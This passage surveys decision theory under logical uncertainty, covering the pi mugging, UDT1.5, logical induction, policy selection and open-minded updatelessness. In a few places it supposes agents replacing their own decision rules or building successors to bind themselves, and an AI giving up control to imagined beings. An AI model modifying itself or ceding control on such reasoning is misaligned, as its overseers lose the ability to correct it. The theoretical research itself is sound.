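The construction also works for an inconsistent theory. One can draw proofs from both PA plus "the digit is odd" and PA plus "the digit is even", and combine the results using any weights. One of these theories is contradictory, but deriving absurdities from it normally requires calculating the digit first, so those proofs are long and have little weight. An agent can estimate the probabilities to any precision from a finite number of proofs.

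In the pi mugging, short proofs in the odd theory show that a paying agent gains $10,000, and short proofs in the even theory show that it loses $100. If the theories have equal weight and the proofs are equally long, paying is worth $4,950 as before. However, the formula looks only at proofs of the relevant form, so a theory counts for less if its proofs of that form are longer. Suppose that P halves with every step and that only the shortest proof in each theory matters. If the proof about the reward is seven steps longer than the proof about the payment, the odd branch's share falls from one half to 1/129, and paying is worth

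(1/129) × 10,000 − (128/129) × 100 ≈ −$22

Just writing the rules of the game differently could add seven steps, so the agent's decision may depend on something irrelevant to whether it should pay.

### Choosing a program to run

An agent that uses these probabilities to choose its answer directly still accepts an ordinary bet on the digit, at the same stakes as the mugging, without checking the digit first. It would do this even if calculating the digit took no time or effort, because it compares only accepting and declining.

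The workshop's solution came from an earlier proposal of Dai's called UDT2, in which an agent chooses which program to run next instead of which value to return. In the resulting algorithm, UDT1.5, A() looks for the program B with the highest expected utility, using random proofs of statements of the form "if A runs B, then U() = u". It then runs B and returns B's output. With equal weights on the two theories and proofs of equal length, the candidates are worth the following amounts in dollars:

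| Program B | Ordinary bet | Pi mugging |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the bet, or pay if asked, without calculating | 4,950 | 4,950 |
| Calculate the digit, and accept or pay only if it is odd | 5,000 | 0 |
| Decline the bet, or refuse to pay | 0 | 0 |

The agent can tell that calculating the digit is advantageous before it does the calculation. The odd theory contains a short proof that a program that calculates the digit will find it odd and accept the bet, and the even theory contains a short proof that the program will decline. The agent therefore chooses to calculate when it faces the ordinary bet and to pay when it faces Omega, as Slepnev wanted. If the agent receives observations, it passes them to B, so choosing B amounts to choosing a policy.

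UDT1.5 shows that expected value over contradictory theories can be well defined, and that an agent could approximate it. But Slepnev says that the algorithm solves the problem "given a suitable prior", which the agent's designers have to provide. If they give all the weight to the theory with the true digit, the algorithm doesn't pay. A defender of the zero-value claim can therefore accept the construction and give the false theory zero weight.

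### Prices for mathematical statements

Logical induction, the method that Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues published in 2016, produces probabilities for mathematical statements without anyone choosing them by hand. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, explains it in terms of betting. A traditional argument for the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. An agent that does not know every theorem cannot be expected to avoid all such bets, since a bookmaker who has calculated a digit can always profit from an agent that has not. Logical induction requires only that no bookmaker with an efficiently computable strategy can win unlimited amounts of money without risking unlimited losses.

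A logical inductor works like a market. Every day, it sets prices for tickets that pay $1 if a given mathematical statement is true. Traders buy and sell these tickets while a separate process slowly proves theorems. Suppose the inductor prices "this digit of pi is 7" at 30 cents for one distant digit after another. If about a tenth of the digits are 7s, a trader who keeps selling these tickets makes an average of about 20 cents on each. To avoid such losses, the inductor has to learn to charge about 10 cents, and it does so before anyone has calculated the digits. Similarly, it learns to price "this digit is odd" at about 50 cents.

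A comment under Yuan's post explains how an algorithm can find such prices. The algorithm combines all the efficiently computable traders into one giant trader. Each trader's strategy has to change continuously with the price, so a trader cannot switch abruptly from selling to buying when a price passes 60 cents. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that at some prices the giant trader makes no trades. If the market uses those prices, neither the giant trader nor any trader it contains can exploit the market.

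Logical induction thus gives an agent a reason to assign a probability of one half to a digit being odd before it calculates the digit. It is less clear how the agent should use these probabilities to make decisions. Scott Garrabrant describes two difficulties in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, and both bear on the impossible branch.

### Bets that nobody settles

The first difficulty appears even when an agent only has to choose between $5 and $10. Suppose the agent uses a logical inductor to estimate the expected payoff of each choice, then takes whichever is higher. These estimates come from conditional bets, which are void if the condition is false. A trader with most of the market's money could push the expected payoff of taking the $10 below $5 by betting heavily against it. The agent would then take the $5, which voids the bets about taking the $10, so the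 trader would lose nothing and could do the same the next day.

In this example, an inductor can avoid the mistake if it gives probability 1 to whatever has been proved and keeps its beliefs consistent with simple logic. But Garrabrant is concerned with decisions where the agent cannot prove what its actions would lead to and has to generalize from experience.

A common remedy is exploration, where the agent occasionally takes each action at random. The $10 bets are then sometimes settled, the trader loses money, and the agent learns to take the $10 almost every time. But a random action can be disastrous, and it may have different consequences from the same action taken by choice. Garrabrant imagines a predictor that gives the agent a much larger reward if it expects the agent to take the $5. The predictor knows no more than the agent and cannot foresee when the agent will explore, so exploring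 does not change the prediction. When the agent explores, it finds that taking the $10 always brings in $5 more. It therefore learns to take the $10 and loses the larger reward.

In the pi mugging, the inductor has the same trouble with the odd branch once someone has proved that the digit is even. No bet on what would have happened if the digit had been odd will ever be settled, so a trader could push the expected reward there to $10,000, $0 or any other amount. Exploration can make an agent occasionally take the $10, but it cannot help here because the agent has no way to make the digit odd. The inductor can learn from other games that Omega rewards payers when the digit is odd, and it can use this to estimate the reward before it calculates the digit. Once it has calculated that the digit is even, its estimate has no more support than a conditional derived from a contradiction.

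### A hidden bit

Garrabrant's second difficulty concerns an agent that knows too much, as in counterfactual mugging. A bit b is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The agent knows the value of b, but the predictor will not learn it until much later. In every other respect the predictor is far more powerful than the agent, and it knows exactly what the agent would do if someone gave it a false value of b.

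The agent again chooses between $5 and $10. If b is 1, it also receives a large reward, provided that the predictor expects it to take the $5 when b is 0. With a reward of $100, the policies earn the following amounts in dollars:

| Policy | b = 0 | b = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the $10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Take the $5 if b = 0 and the $10 if b = 1 | 5 | 110 | 57.50 |
| Always take the $5 | 5 | 105 | 55 |
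| Take the $10 if b = 0 and the $5 if b = 1 | 10 | 5 | 7.50 |

When b is 0, taking the $5 is like paying Omega.

An agent that relies on a logical inductor learns to take the $10 every time. When b is 1, its choice has no effect on what it would have done if b had been 0. When b is 0, there is no reward to win. The agent averages $10, although it could have averaged $57.50. Exploration does not cause the failure here, because the predictor can foresee when the agent will explore.

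Garrabrant thinks situations like this are common. Someone who has no secret may still refuse to answer questions, even though this hurts them socially, so that refusing gives nothing away when they do have one. Garrabrant says poker is all about this. An agent that does not yet know b, but knows it will later take the $10 either way, would also like to commit now to taking the $5 when b is 0. The agent therefore has a reason to replace its own decision rule, as in Slepnev's argument about writing a successor.

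An ordinary updateless agent can handle this case by going back to its prior and following the policy in the second row. A logical inductor has no such prior. A Bayesian's current beliefs are its original beliefs plus a list of observations, so one can remove an observation to see what the agent would have believed without it. A logical inductor changes its beliefs as it thinks, but not by updating on a list of observations. It does have very early beliefs, but it formed them when it had learned almost no mathematics.

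One attempt to provide a prior used universal inductors, which spread their belief over many logical theories. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains that an agent built this way is updateless about which theory is true, but not about the results of computations. For example, PA does not settle Con(PA), so an agent that accepts PA can give weight to both a theory where Con(PA) is true and one where it is false. But PA settles every digit of pi, so no consistent extension of PA provides a branch with a different digit.

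*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* proposes a more direct repair. The agent runs its logical inductor for a short time, then uses these early beliefs to choose a policy for how to use the beliefs it will form by running the inductor longer. If the early beliefs assign equal probability to the two parities, the agent will decide to follow its later beliefs in an ordinary bet on the digit and disregard them in the pi mugging. This is close to what UDT1.5 does by choosing a program. The post describes the approach as a fairly direct way around the difficulty, but one that is not expected to yield the insights of a real solution. The result also depends on the agent choosing its policy early enough, because if its beliefs already include the digit, it will favour refusing.

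*An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* examines whether solving Garrabrant's first difficulty would also solve the second. It assumes that the agent has a trustworthy set of axioms for logical counterfactuals and can use them to prove how much it would have earned by following a different strategy. The agent could then use those results as a substitute for being updateless. But for the pi mugging, the axioms would already have to determine what a paying agent earns when the digit is odd, which is one of the two numbers the agent was missing.

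### Beliefs as observations

Demski and colleagues return to the missing prior in *Understanding Trust*. They call the prior of an agent with logical uncertainty "terrible", because a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. An agent that always acted on its earliest beliefs could therefore follow a bad policy forever because it was wrong about mathematics before it had time to think.

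They want such an agent to act as if it had updated whenever that benefits it. To illustrate, they change the coin version of the mugging so that the agent pays $10 on heads and can win $100 on tails. The coin is biased, with every bias equally likely, and Omega shows the agent some practice tosses before the real one.

In version A, Omega asks what the agent would do on heads after seeing those same practice tosses. If p is the probability of heads given the practice tosses, paying is worth

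(1 − p) × 100 − p × 10

so the agent should pay as long as p is below 10/11. For example, after ten heads in ten practice tosses, p is 11/12. Paying is then worth about −$0.83, and even an updateless agent refuses.

In version B, Omega considers every series of practice tosses the agent might have seen, and on tails it pays the $100 with a probability equal to the overall probability that the agent would pay. The agent should now pay no matter which series it has seen. Being willing to pay after a particular series adds $50 times the probability of that series to the expected reward, since the real toss lands tails half the time overall, and costs at most $10 times that probability.

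An updateless agent thus uses the practice tosses when Omega's prediction takes them into account and disregards them when it does not. Demski and colleagues express this by splitting expected utility into branches. If φ says that the agent responds in a certain way to one observation, and o ranges over everything it might observe, then

E[u | φ] = Σ p(o | φ) × E[u | φ, o]

If the agent's response changes neither the probabilities of the branches nor the expected utility in any other branch, the agent can choose it by looking only at the branch it is in, as an updating agent would. An ordinary bet on a digit of pi meets this condition, but the pi mugging does not, because paying on an even digit affects the reward on an odd one.

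Applying the formula to mathematics requires defining what counts as an observation when an agent learns by thinking. Demski and colleagues use the agent's entire belief state, so a policy assigns an action to each belief state the agent might reach. But on any given day, a logical inductor has prices for only finitely many statements, and a statement listing all those prices is far longer than any statement it has priced. The inductor therefore has no meaningful probability for the "observation" that it will have a particular set of beliefs.

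Sam Eisenstat proposed a solution called Bayesian Logical Induction, which *Understanding Trust* describes in an appendix. It adds rules for the prices of these very long statements. If the agent assumes that tomorrow's price list will be Q, its probability for any statement must be the price of that statement in Q. Today's probability must also equal the average of the prices that tomorrow might bring:

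P(today) = Σ P(tomorrow's list is Q) × (price in Q)

Tomorrow, the agent can treat its new beliefs as the result of an ordinary Bayesian update on the price list. This gives it an earlier state to return to, which Garrabrant's second difficulty seemed to rule out.

Suppose the agent will finish calculating a digit tomorrow and now gives probability ½ to the digit being odd. It can satisfy the second rule by expecting the price of "odd" to be 1 or 0 with equal probability, since ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. But it can also satisfy the rule by being certain that the price will still be ½. It then gives probability 0 to ever knowing the digit, yet has to update on learning it when it finishes the calculation. Demski and colleagues recognize that the rules allow this unsatisfying solution and say that the proposal still seems incomplete.

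The agent must also be able to judge what would happen if it followed a given policy. For this purpose, Martín Soto suggested a further rule that an agent should believe every instance of a general statement, however long, to the extent that it believes the statement itself. Demski and colleagues' unproved conjecture about agents with logical uncertainty depends on rules of this kind. Soto and Demski had earlier produced a version of updateless decision theory for logical inductors, which *Understanding Trust* describes as "not a very good one".

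Their existing theorems also assume a good deal of self-knowledge. One covers an agent that chooses each response separately, so it does not know in advance what it will do in other situations. It must still estimate the value of its future choice as accurately as if it knew that choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. An agent that is still unsure about the relevant mathematics often cannot do this.

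### Being uncertain which program one is

Another way to handle the agent's own choices is to make it uncertain about what kind of program it is. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) develop such a theory for interacting agents. In the standard theory they build on, an agent has beliefs about its environment and treats its own policy as separate. Their agents have beliefs about whole universes, each of which determines both what the agent observes and what it does. The agent therefore predicts its own actions as well as its observations, and learns about itself by watching what it does.

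When such an agent considers an action, it estimates what the universe is like if it takes that action. When two copies of the same program play a prisoner's dilemma, each takes its own cooperation as evidence that the other will cooperate. This is because a universe with two copies of one program has a shorter description than a universe with two unrelated programs, and the agent's prior gives higher probability to shorter descriptions. The agent only has to consider the various programs it might be, much as in Kocurek's looser reading of functional decision theory. It does not have to suppose that a fixed program returns something other than its actual output.

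This removes one use of logical counterfactuals, but it does not provide a branch where the digit of pi is different, since every universe the agent considers is one a program could generate. The agent also updates on its history. Once it has checked the digit and Omega has asked for the $100, it puts almost all its weight on universes where it will never receive the reward, so it refuses. It would refuse in the coin version for the same reason.

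An agent that is uncertain about its own program may still be wrong about actions it does not take. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the agent's predictions become accurate if the real universe is among those it considers, but this result applies only to the history that actually unfolds. They also prove that, in games with several agents, each agent eventually does nearly the best it can according to its own beliefs. The agents must meet further conditions for their behaviour to also be best given how similar they really are.

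The theory is also about idealized agents, which form expectations by averaging over the outputs of all the programs in their collection. The most general versions use an oracle that answers questions no ordinary computer can answer. An agent with such powers would already know every digit of pi, so the theory does not specify what weights an agent should use before it has computed a digit.

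## Which of its own calculations should an agent ignore when it chooses a policy?

An agent that calculates an even digit and still pays Omega is choosing its policy as if it had not done the calculation. It cannot ignore all of its mathematics, because it needs some to compare policies. In *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, Dai asks how much an agent should ignore. If Omega uses the first digit of pi, which is 3, instead of the millionth, the staples maximizer's argument for the deal works just as well. Dai's other example is an agent that does not know that 1 + 1 = 2. It is hard to say what deals such an agent would have made, since it presumably could not work out that 10²⁰ paperclips are more than 10¹⁰.

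According to a comment under *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, an AI that ignores too much of what it knows may give up control to beings that people don't think exist, and one that ignores too little may miss chances to cooperate with distant agents that reason as it does.

### Ignoring no calculations

The simplest answer is that the agent should update on everything it calculates and stay updateless about everything it observes. This turns Nesov's zero-value claim into a design rule, and the agent's designers don't have to decide whether impossible branches exist.

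A LessWrong commenter favoured this rule because it never discourages an agent from thinking clearly and still lets the agent cooperate in the kinds of Newcomb-like problems that are common in practice. The commenter accepted that the agent would do badly in a world full of pi muggings, but saw no reason to expect such a world. An agent that did expect a pi mugging could bind itself in advance, for example by building a successor that pays.

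The first reason is too strong. In the pi mugging, an agent that has not yet calculated the digit would do better not to calculate it, or to commit to a policy first. The rule does discourage calculation in that game, so the case for the rule depends on such games being rare.

A reviewer of Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) supports a similar division, because no agent can both learn and follow its original prior forever. The reviewer would be "priorist" about physics, judging policies by the original prior, and "postist" about logic, judging them by what the agent has since learned.

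Martín Soto doubted that there is a sharp line between calculations and observations, citing the philosopher W. V. Quine, who argued that no such line separates truths of logic and meaning from truths of fact. The commenter answered that the agent's design provides one, because whatever arrives through the agent's input channel is an observation and whatever it works out internally is a calculation. This line is clear, but it makes the decision depend on how the agent learned the digit. An agent that reads the 8 in a printed table has made an observation, so it keeps its equal weights and pays, but it refuses to pay if it checks the table by calculating the digit itself.

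Jessica Taylor's proposal of policy-dependent source code takes a similar approach. An agent that can prove that its program A refuses to pay reaches a contradiction if it supposes that A pays. Taylor's agent instead supposes that it has a different program, B, and that its programmers' history differed in whatever way led them to write B. The worlds it imagines this way are consistent, so the agent can update on logical facts and still consider actions it will not take. In the pi mugging, it can imagine having been built to pay, but it has no reason to pay because the 10,000th digit is even in every world it considers.

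A critic worried that these alternative worlds could be misleading. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between left, which gives a reward of 10, and right, which gives 5. To evaluate going right, it must imagine programmers who wrote a program that goes right despite all the evidence. If a tenth of such worlds contain enormous rewards, going right may look attractive, and the critic thought the agent might never learn to go left more than about 90% of the time. Taylor replied that it is even stranger to imagine a perfect optimizer choosing the worse option. The critic found the approach more plausible after the exchange but still expected this problem. The critic also disliked treating logical and empirical uncertainty so differently, but admitted that the only known way to treat them alike was to update on both.

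### Is the agent an algorithm?

Anthony DiGiovanni questions one motive for ignoring calculations. Many people who write about updateless decision theory think an agent should see itself as an algorithm, an abstract procedure that many physical systems could run. As DiGiovanni tentatively reconstructs the argument, an algorithm that runs in many possible worlds might sensibly follow a policy that ignores the fact that the first digit of pi is odd. DiGiovanni finds this bizarre, and thinks it more plausible that algorithms are just abstractions for describing what physical systems do. An agent also doesn't need to be an algorithm to cooperate with an exact copy in a prisoner's dilemma, since a physical agent can treat its own choice as evidence of the copy's.

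One defender answered that the algorithmic view at least promises to make decisions well defined. An AI that knows its source code S can define the consequences of an action X as whatever follows logically from "S outputs X", but it could never know its physical state in full detail. The defender did not know how to apply this to humans, who cannot access their source code, and counted that against the view. DiGiovanni thought "decision" might be a vague concept that one can still reason about.

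Another defender argued that an infinite universe must contain exact physical copies of you, so you cannot identify yourself with just one of them. DiGiovanni replied that a copy of you is still someone else, and that the disputed claims in decision theory concern copies that do not physically exist.

Even if DiGiovanni is wrong and you are an algorithm, it does not follow that you should ignore calculations. An algorithm that runs in many possible worlds has a reason to set aside whatever differs between them, such as how a coin landed. But the first digit of pi is 3 in all of them. A branch where it is even exists only if we add impossible worlds, and the algorithmic view gives no reason to add them.

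### Keeping the original prior

Slepnev proposes the other extreme, which is to freeze the creators' logical prior for good. The agent then uses later calculations only to carry out its policy, never to evaluate policies. This is attractive because the agent pays in the pi mugging without anyone having to bind it, and because what the creators knew settles Dai's regress.

Demski's objection begins with an endlessly repeated mugging. Omega returns every week to ask for another $100 because of the same coin toss, and says that it would have paid the agent $10,000 every week if the coin had landed the other way. An updateless agent that pays in the first week pays forever, because it never changes the weights it gives to the two outcomes. By the hundredth week, the agent has paid $10,000. Demski suspects that many people who paid at first would by then feel foolish for spending so much on a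 branch that never existed, and would feel more foolish if Omega had used a digit instead of a coin.

One reader saw no difference between this and a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment. That seems right. Demski later accepted that the example appeals mainly to people who already share the intuition.

Demski's other example is Lizard World. Suppose the agent's prior gives equal weight to Earth and to a world run by lizards, who reward agents for having a policy of updating. On Earth, Omega offers the usual coin mugging. If the lizards' reward is worth R dollars, then

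paying on Earth: ½ × 4,950 = 2,475

refusing on Earth: ½ × R

and the agent refuses Omega if R is more than $4,950. It may have lived on Earth for years without seeing a lizard, but this makes no difference, because it still uses the original weights. The usual claim that updateless agents pay Omega therefore assumes that nothing like Lizard World has much influence in their prior. That is a large assumption for an agent that starts with a broad prior, and it needs one to be able to learn about unfamiliar worlds.

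A reader replied that agents that update have the same problem, since someone might start out confident that God rewards people after death for not eating apples. Demski answered that such a person can at least give this hypothesis less weight as evidence comes in, whereas an updateless agent cannot. Another reader expected worlds that reward a policy to be balanced by others that punish it. Demski admitted overstating the problem but doubted that everything would cancel out.

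Slepnev pointed out that an updateless agent can still learn in ordinary cases. Suppose one envelope contains $100, opening another costs $10,000, and a long computation will reveal which is which. An updateless agent with enough time does the computation and opens the envelope with the $100, because that is the best policy according to its prior.

Demski agreed that this works when each branch can be judged separately, and gave an example where the branches can't be. An AI thinks it equally likely that it should value puppies or rainbows, and will later find out which. A universe full of puppies is worth 90 if puppies matter, and one full of rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows matter. In the table's last column, whichever value is correct also applies to what the AI does in the other branch.

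| Policy | Only the AI's own branch counts | Both branches count |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make whichever turns out to matter | 95 | 95 |

If only its own branch counts, the AI acts on what it learns. If both branches count, it makes rainbows for the sake of the branch where rainbows matter, even after learning that puppies are what matters. Slepnev was not sure that values that count both branches make sense. Demski replied that a broad prior contains plenty of nonsense, which is hard to exclude without learning. The example has the same structure as the pi mugging, where the agent also acts against what it has learned because of an effect on another branch. Anyone who finds the AI's rainbows absurd needs to explain why paying $100 when the digit is even is different.

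### Thinking for a while before choosing

An agent can avoid the crudest mistakes in its prior by thinking for a while before it chooses a policy. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, an agent that can run its logical inductor up to stage n uses its beliefs from an earlier stage f(n) to choose a policy. It therefore ignores only calculations that it finished after stage f(n).

Suppose the agent needs 10⁸ stages to find a digit of pi, and that f(n) = √n. It knows the digit once n reaches 10⁸, but the beliefs it uses to choose its policy do not include the digit until n reaches 10¹⁶. Between those points, it pays Omega even though it knows that the digit is even. After that, it refuses. The first digit of pi and 1 + 1 = 2 take hardly any calculation, so the agent will normally have settled them before it chooses a policy, and it will turn down deals that depend on ignoring them.

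Choosing f is difficult because if f grows more slowly, the agent will pay over digits that are easier to compute, but it will also choose its policy when it knows less. With f(n) = log₂ n, an agent at stage 10¹⁶ would rely on the beliefs it had at about stage 53, when it might take absurd possibilities seriously. The post accepts this trade-off but gives no guidance on how slowly f should grow.

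More thinking does not always help either. In the Troll Bridge problem, a troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses it as an experiment, so an agent that crosses deliberately is safe. The post sketches a proof that would still lead the agent to conclude that crossing is a bad idea. As long as f keeps growing, the agent eventually finds this proof and stops crossing. One commenter was not convinced that the proof works.

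Another reader suggested adding a level, so that the agent uses its beliefs at stage f(f(n)) to decide how to use those at stage f(n), and those to decide how to use the ones at stage n. With the square-root rule and n = 10¹⁶, the agent would make its first choice at stage 10⁴ instead of 10⁸. A later commenter pointed out that this gives more protection against learning too much, but the agent knows less when it makes that first choice. The commenter concluded that the problem has no general solution, because the agent would have to know which information it should use in order to stop at the right moment, and it could know that only by luck or by having already thought about it.

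### Revising the prior

Open-minded updatelessness lets an agent revise its prior when it thinks of a new possibility, without updating on what it has observed. Macé, Clifton and Kollin developed it in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) for agents that commit themselves before they have thought of everything that matters. A possibility that the agent had already considered and given a low weight doesn't count as new. The agent adds the new possibility to its prior with the weight that possibility should have had from the start, then chooses the best policy by this revised prior.

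An agent might commit to paying Omega and only then think of No-mega, the predictor who rewards people for refusing Omega. If the agent decides that it should have given No-mega a probability above about 0.33, it now refuses to pay, even though Omega turned up and No-mega did not. A reply in the LessWrong discussion of *Open-minded updatelessness* describes a similar choice for Alice, who had never considered that her predictor might be crazy. She could keep judging her commitments as her less aware self did, or judge them by the prior she should have had, given everything she is now aware of. The reply recommends the second option.

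Finding that a digit is even does not by itself make the agent aware of a new possibility, because it had already considered both parities. Under this proposal, it keeps its equal weights and pays. One of the proposal's originators later explained that an agent may also revise its prior by reflecting on how priors should be set. Whether it should honour a deal about the first digit of pi then depends on whether a good prior would treat that digit as uncertain. This turns Dai's regress into a question about priors, which the proposal leaves open.

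A commenter noticed that others could exploit such an agent by threatening it. The agent might never have considered the threat, so hearing it would make the agent revise its prior and perhaps give in. A defender replied that an agent with specific reasons to expect this can revise its prior to account for them, and may then conclude that it should stop revising. That helps only if the agent thinks of the danger before someone makes the threat.

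Demski's version goes further. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which Demski last edited in May 2026, gives the general aim as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* makes this precise. Let P₀ be the agent's original prior, and let Pₙ be that prior updated on everything the agent has learned by time n. At time t, a fully updateless agent uses P₀ and an agent that always updates uses Pₜ. Under a condition Demski calls Eventual Learning, the agent chooses the policy that is best according to P_{f(t)}, where f(t) may lag behind t but must grow without limit.

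For example, let f(t) be t/2, with time in weeks. An agent that learns in week 20 how Omega's coin landed ignores the result until week 40. In the endless mugging, it pays 20 times, losing $2,000, and then stops. If Omega tosses a new coin every week, the agent keeps paying, because its delayed beliefs include what it has learned about Omega's reliability but never the latest toss. If the delay also applies to calculations, the agent ignores a digit it has just calculated and uses one it has known for a long time. This deals with the first digit of pi, but someone still has to choose the length of the delay.

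Demski also considers a stricter condition, Learning-UDT, which requires that for every n there is a time after which all the agent's decisions are best by Pₙ. The agent must therefore eventually make decisions that are best by both its original prior and its later beliefs. No agent can do this in the endless mugging, because paying is always best by P₀ and refusing is always best by the beliefs the agent has after seeing the coin. The condition works only if the effects of one branch on another are limited, and Demski concedes that they may not be limited in reality.

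Demski argues for some rule like Eventual Learning, but does not insist that every rational agent must satisfy it. Suppose designers want an AI to use the designers' prior, which they have narrowed down to two candidates. Using an equal mixture of the two would lead to a catastrophe by the standards of the correct one, so the designers would want the AI to find out which is correct and drop the other. Demski thinks people are in the same position, since they are still working out which prior they should use. This is a good reason to correct a mistaken prior, but it does not obviously apply to a digit that the agent was right to treat as uncertain before calculating it.

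An imaginary critic in Demski's post objects that any agent that updates has a reason to make itself more updateless. Demski replied in 2024 that nobody had proved that updateless agents avoid modifying themselves. Demski and colleagues have since proved results of this kind for agents that keep one prior in a fair world, which weakens the reply. Demski had also argued that an agent with a broad prior knows so little that it may well modify itself by mistake.

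### Letting the branches bargain

Demski credits Scott Garrabrant and the LessWrong user Diffractor with an alternative in which the branches bargain over the policy. Suppose an agent starts with $500, and Omega will ask it for $100 five times because of a single coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, the agent would have received $10,000 for each time it would have paid. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule, maximizes the product of what the parties end up with, here assuming that each would get nothing if they failed to agree.

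| Payments | Final wealth in the branch that pays | Final wealth in the other branch | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $400 | $10,500 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $300 | $20,500 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $200 | $30,500 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $100 | $40,500 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $0 | $50,500 | 0 |

The agent should pay twice and then refuse, whereas by ordinary expected value it should pay all five times. This gives some support to people who are willing to pay once but not indefinitely. But Demski notes that the branch that pays gets nothing in return, so it would agree only as part of a larger bargain. With a digit of pi, one of the parties to that bargain would also be impossible. Demski suggested that these ideas might connect to work on geometric averages, and published a post called *Geometric UDT* in November 2025.

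### Can an agent have both advantages?

In 2024, Soto argued that no proposal can combine all the benefits of learning with all the benefits of being updateless. An agent that uses what it has calculated does better wherever the answer is useful, but it loses the cooperation of its counterpart in the other branch. The agent can't avoid this trade-off by learning everything first and then deciding what to use. If that decision depends on everything it has learned, an agent that has found an even digit can decide to refuse, and if it doesn't depend on what the agent has learned, the agent is just following its prior.

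The conflict disappears if the agent can foresee every situation in which the digit will matter. In Soto's example, a quiz-show host might ask for the parity of the trillionth digit of pi. An agent that expects this can plan to calculate the digit for the host but ignore it when dealing with Omega. But a real agent cannot plan for every use of its mathematics, and its prior may be badly wrong about the situations it does foresee.

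Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to fear information, because it can learn anything and then respond as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, and said the real choice is how much the agent's actions should depend on what it learns. Another participant added that an agent may already know a fact when it chooses its policy, as long as it does not use the fact until it applies the policy. The agent therefore has no reason to avoid learning the digit. But it must still decide how much of its knowledge to use in choosing the policy, and it decides this using a prior that could be mistaken.

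Soto's main concern is an agent that commits itself because of a bad prior and never corrects it. Suppose two agents want the same prize and each can insist or yield. An agent that yields gets 0, an agent that insists while the other yields gets 10, and if both insist, each loses 100. If q is the probability that the other will yield, insisting is worth

10q − 100(1 − q)

which is positive when q is above about 91%. Two agents that both start out 95% confident will both commit themselves to insisting, and each will lose 100. Thinking about the other agent first might prevent this, but it also carries a risk. If the other agent can foresee that you will work out what it has done and respond sensibly, it has a reason to commit itself first and leave you to yield. Both agents may therefore rush to commit themselves while they know very little, a problem known as a commitment race.

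An agent that always updates on its calculations yields once it works out that the other agent has committed. This avoids the worst outcome, which is part of the rule's appeal. If every agent followed the rule, none would gain by committing before it had thought. Soto doubts that they all would, because agents with different priors may commit before they have learned enough to agree. An agent that follows the rule could then repeatedly lose the prize to agents that don't.

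Soto sees some hope, because agents might discover that learning about certain subjects is usually safe, and that could be enough for most purposes. Diffractor has unpublished results suggesting that an agent can find updateless policies that eventually do well, as long as not too much information would be harmful to learn. Both suggestions depend on a fairly benign environment, and an agent that has to choose its policy before thinking much may not know whether it is in one.
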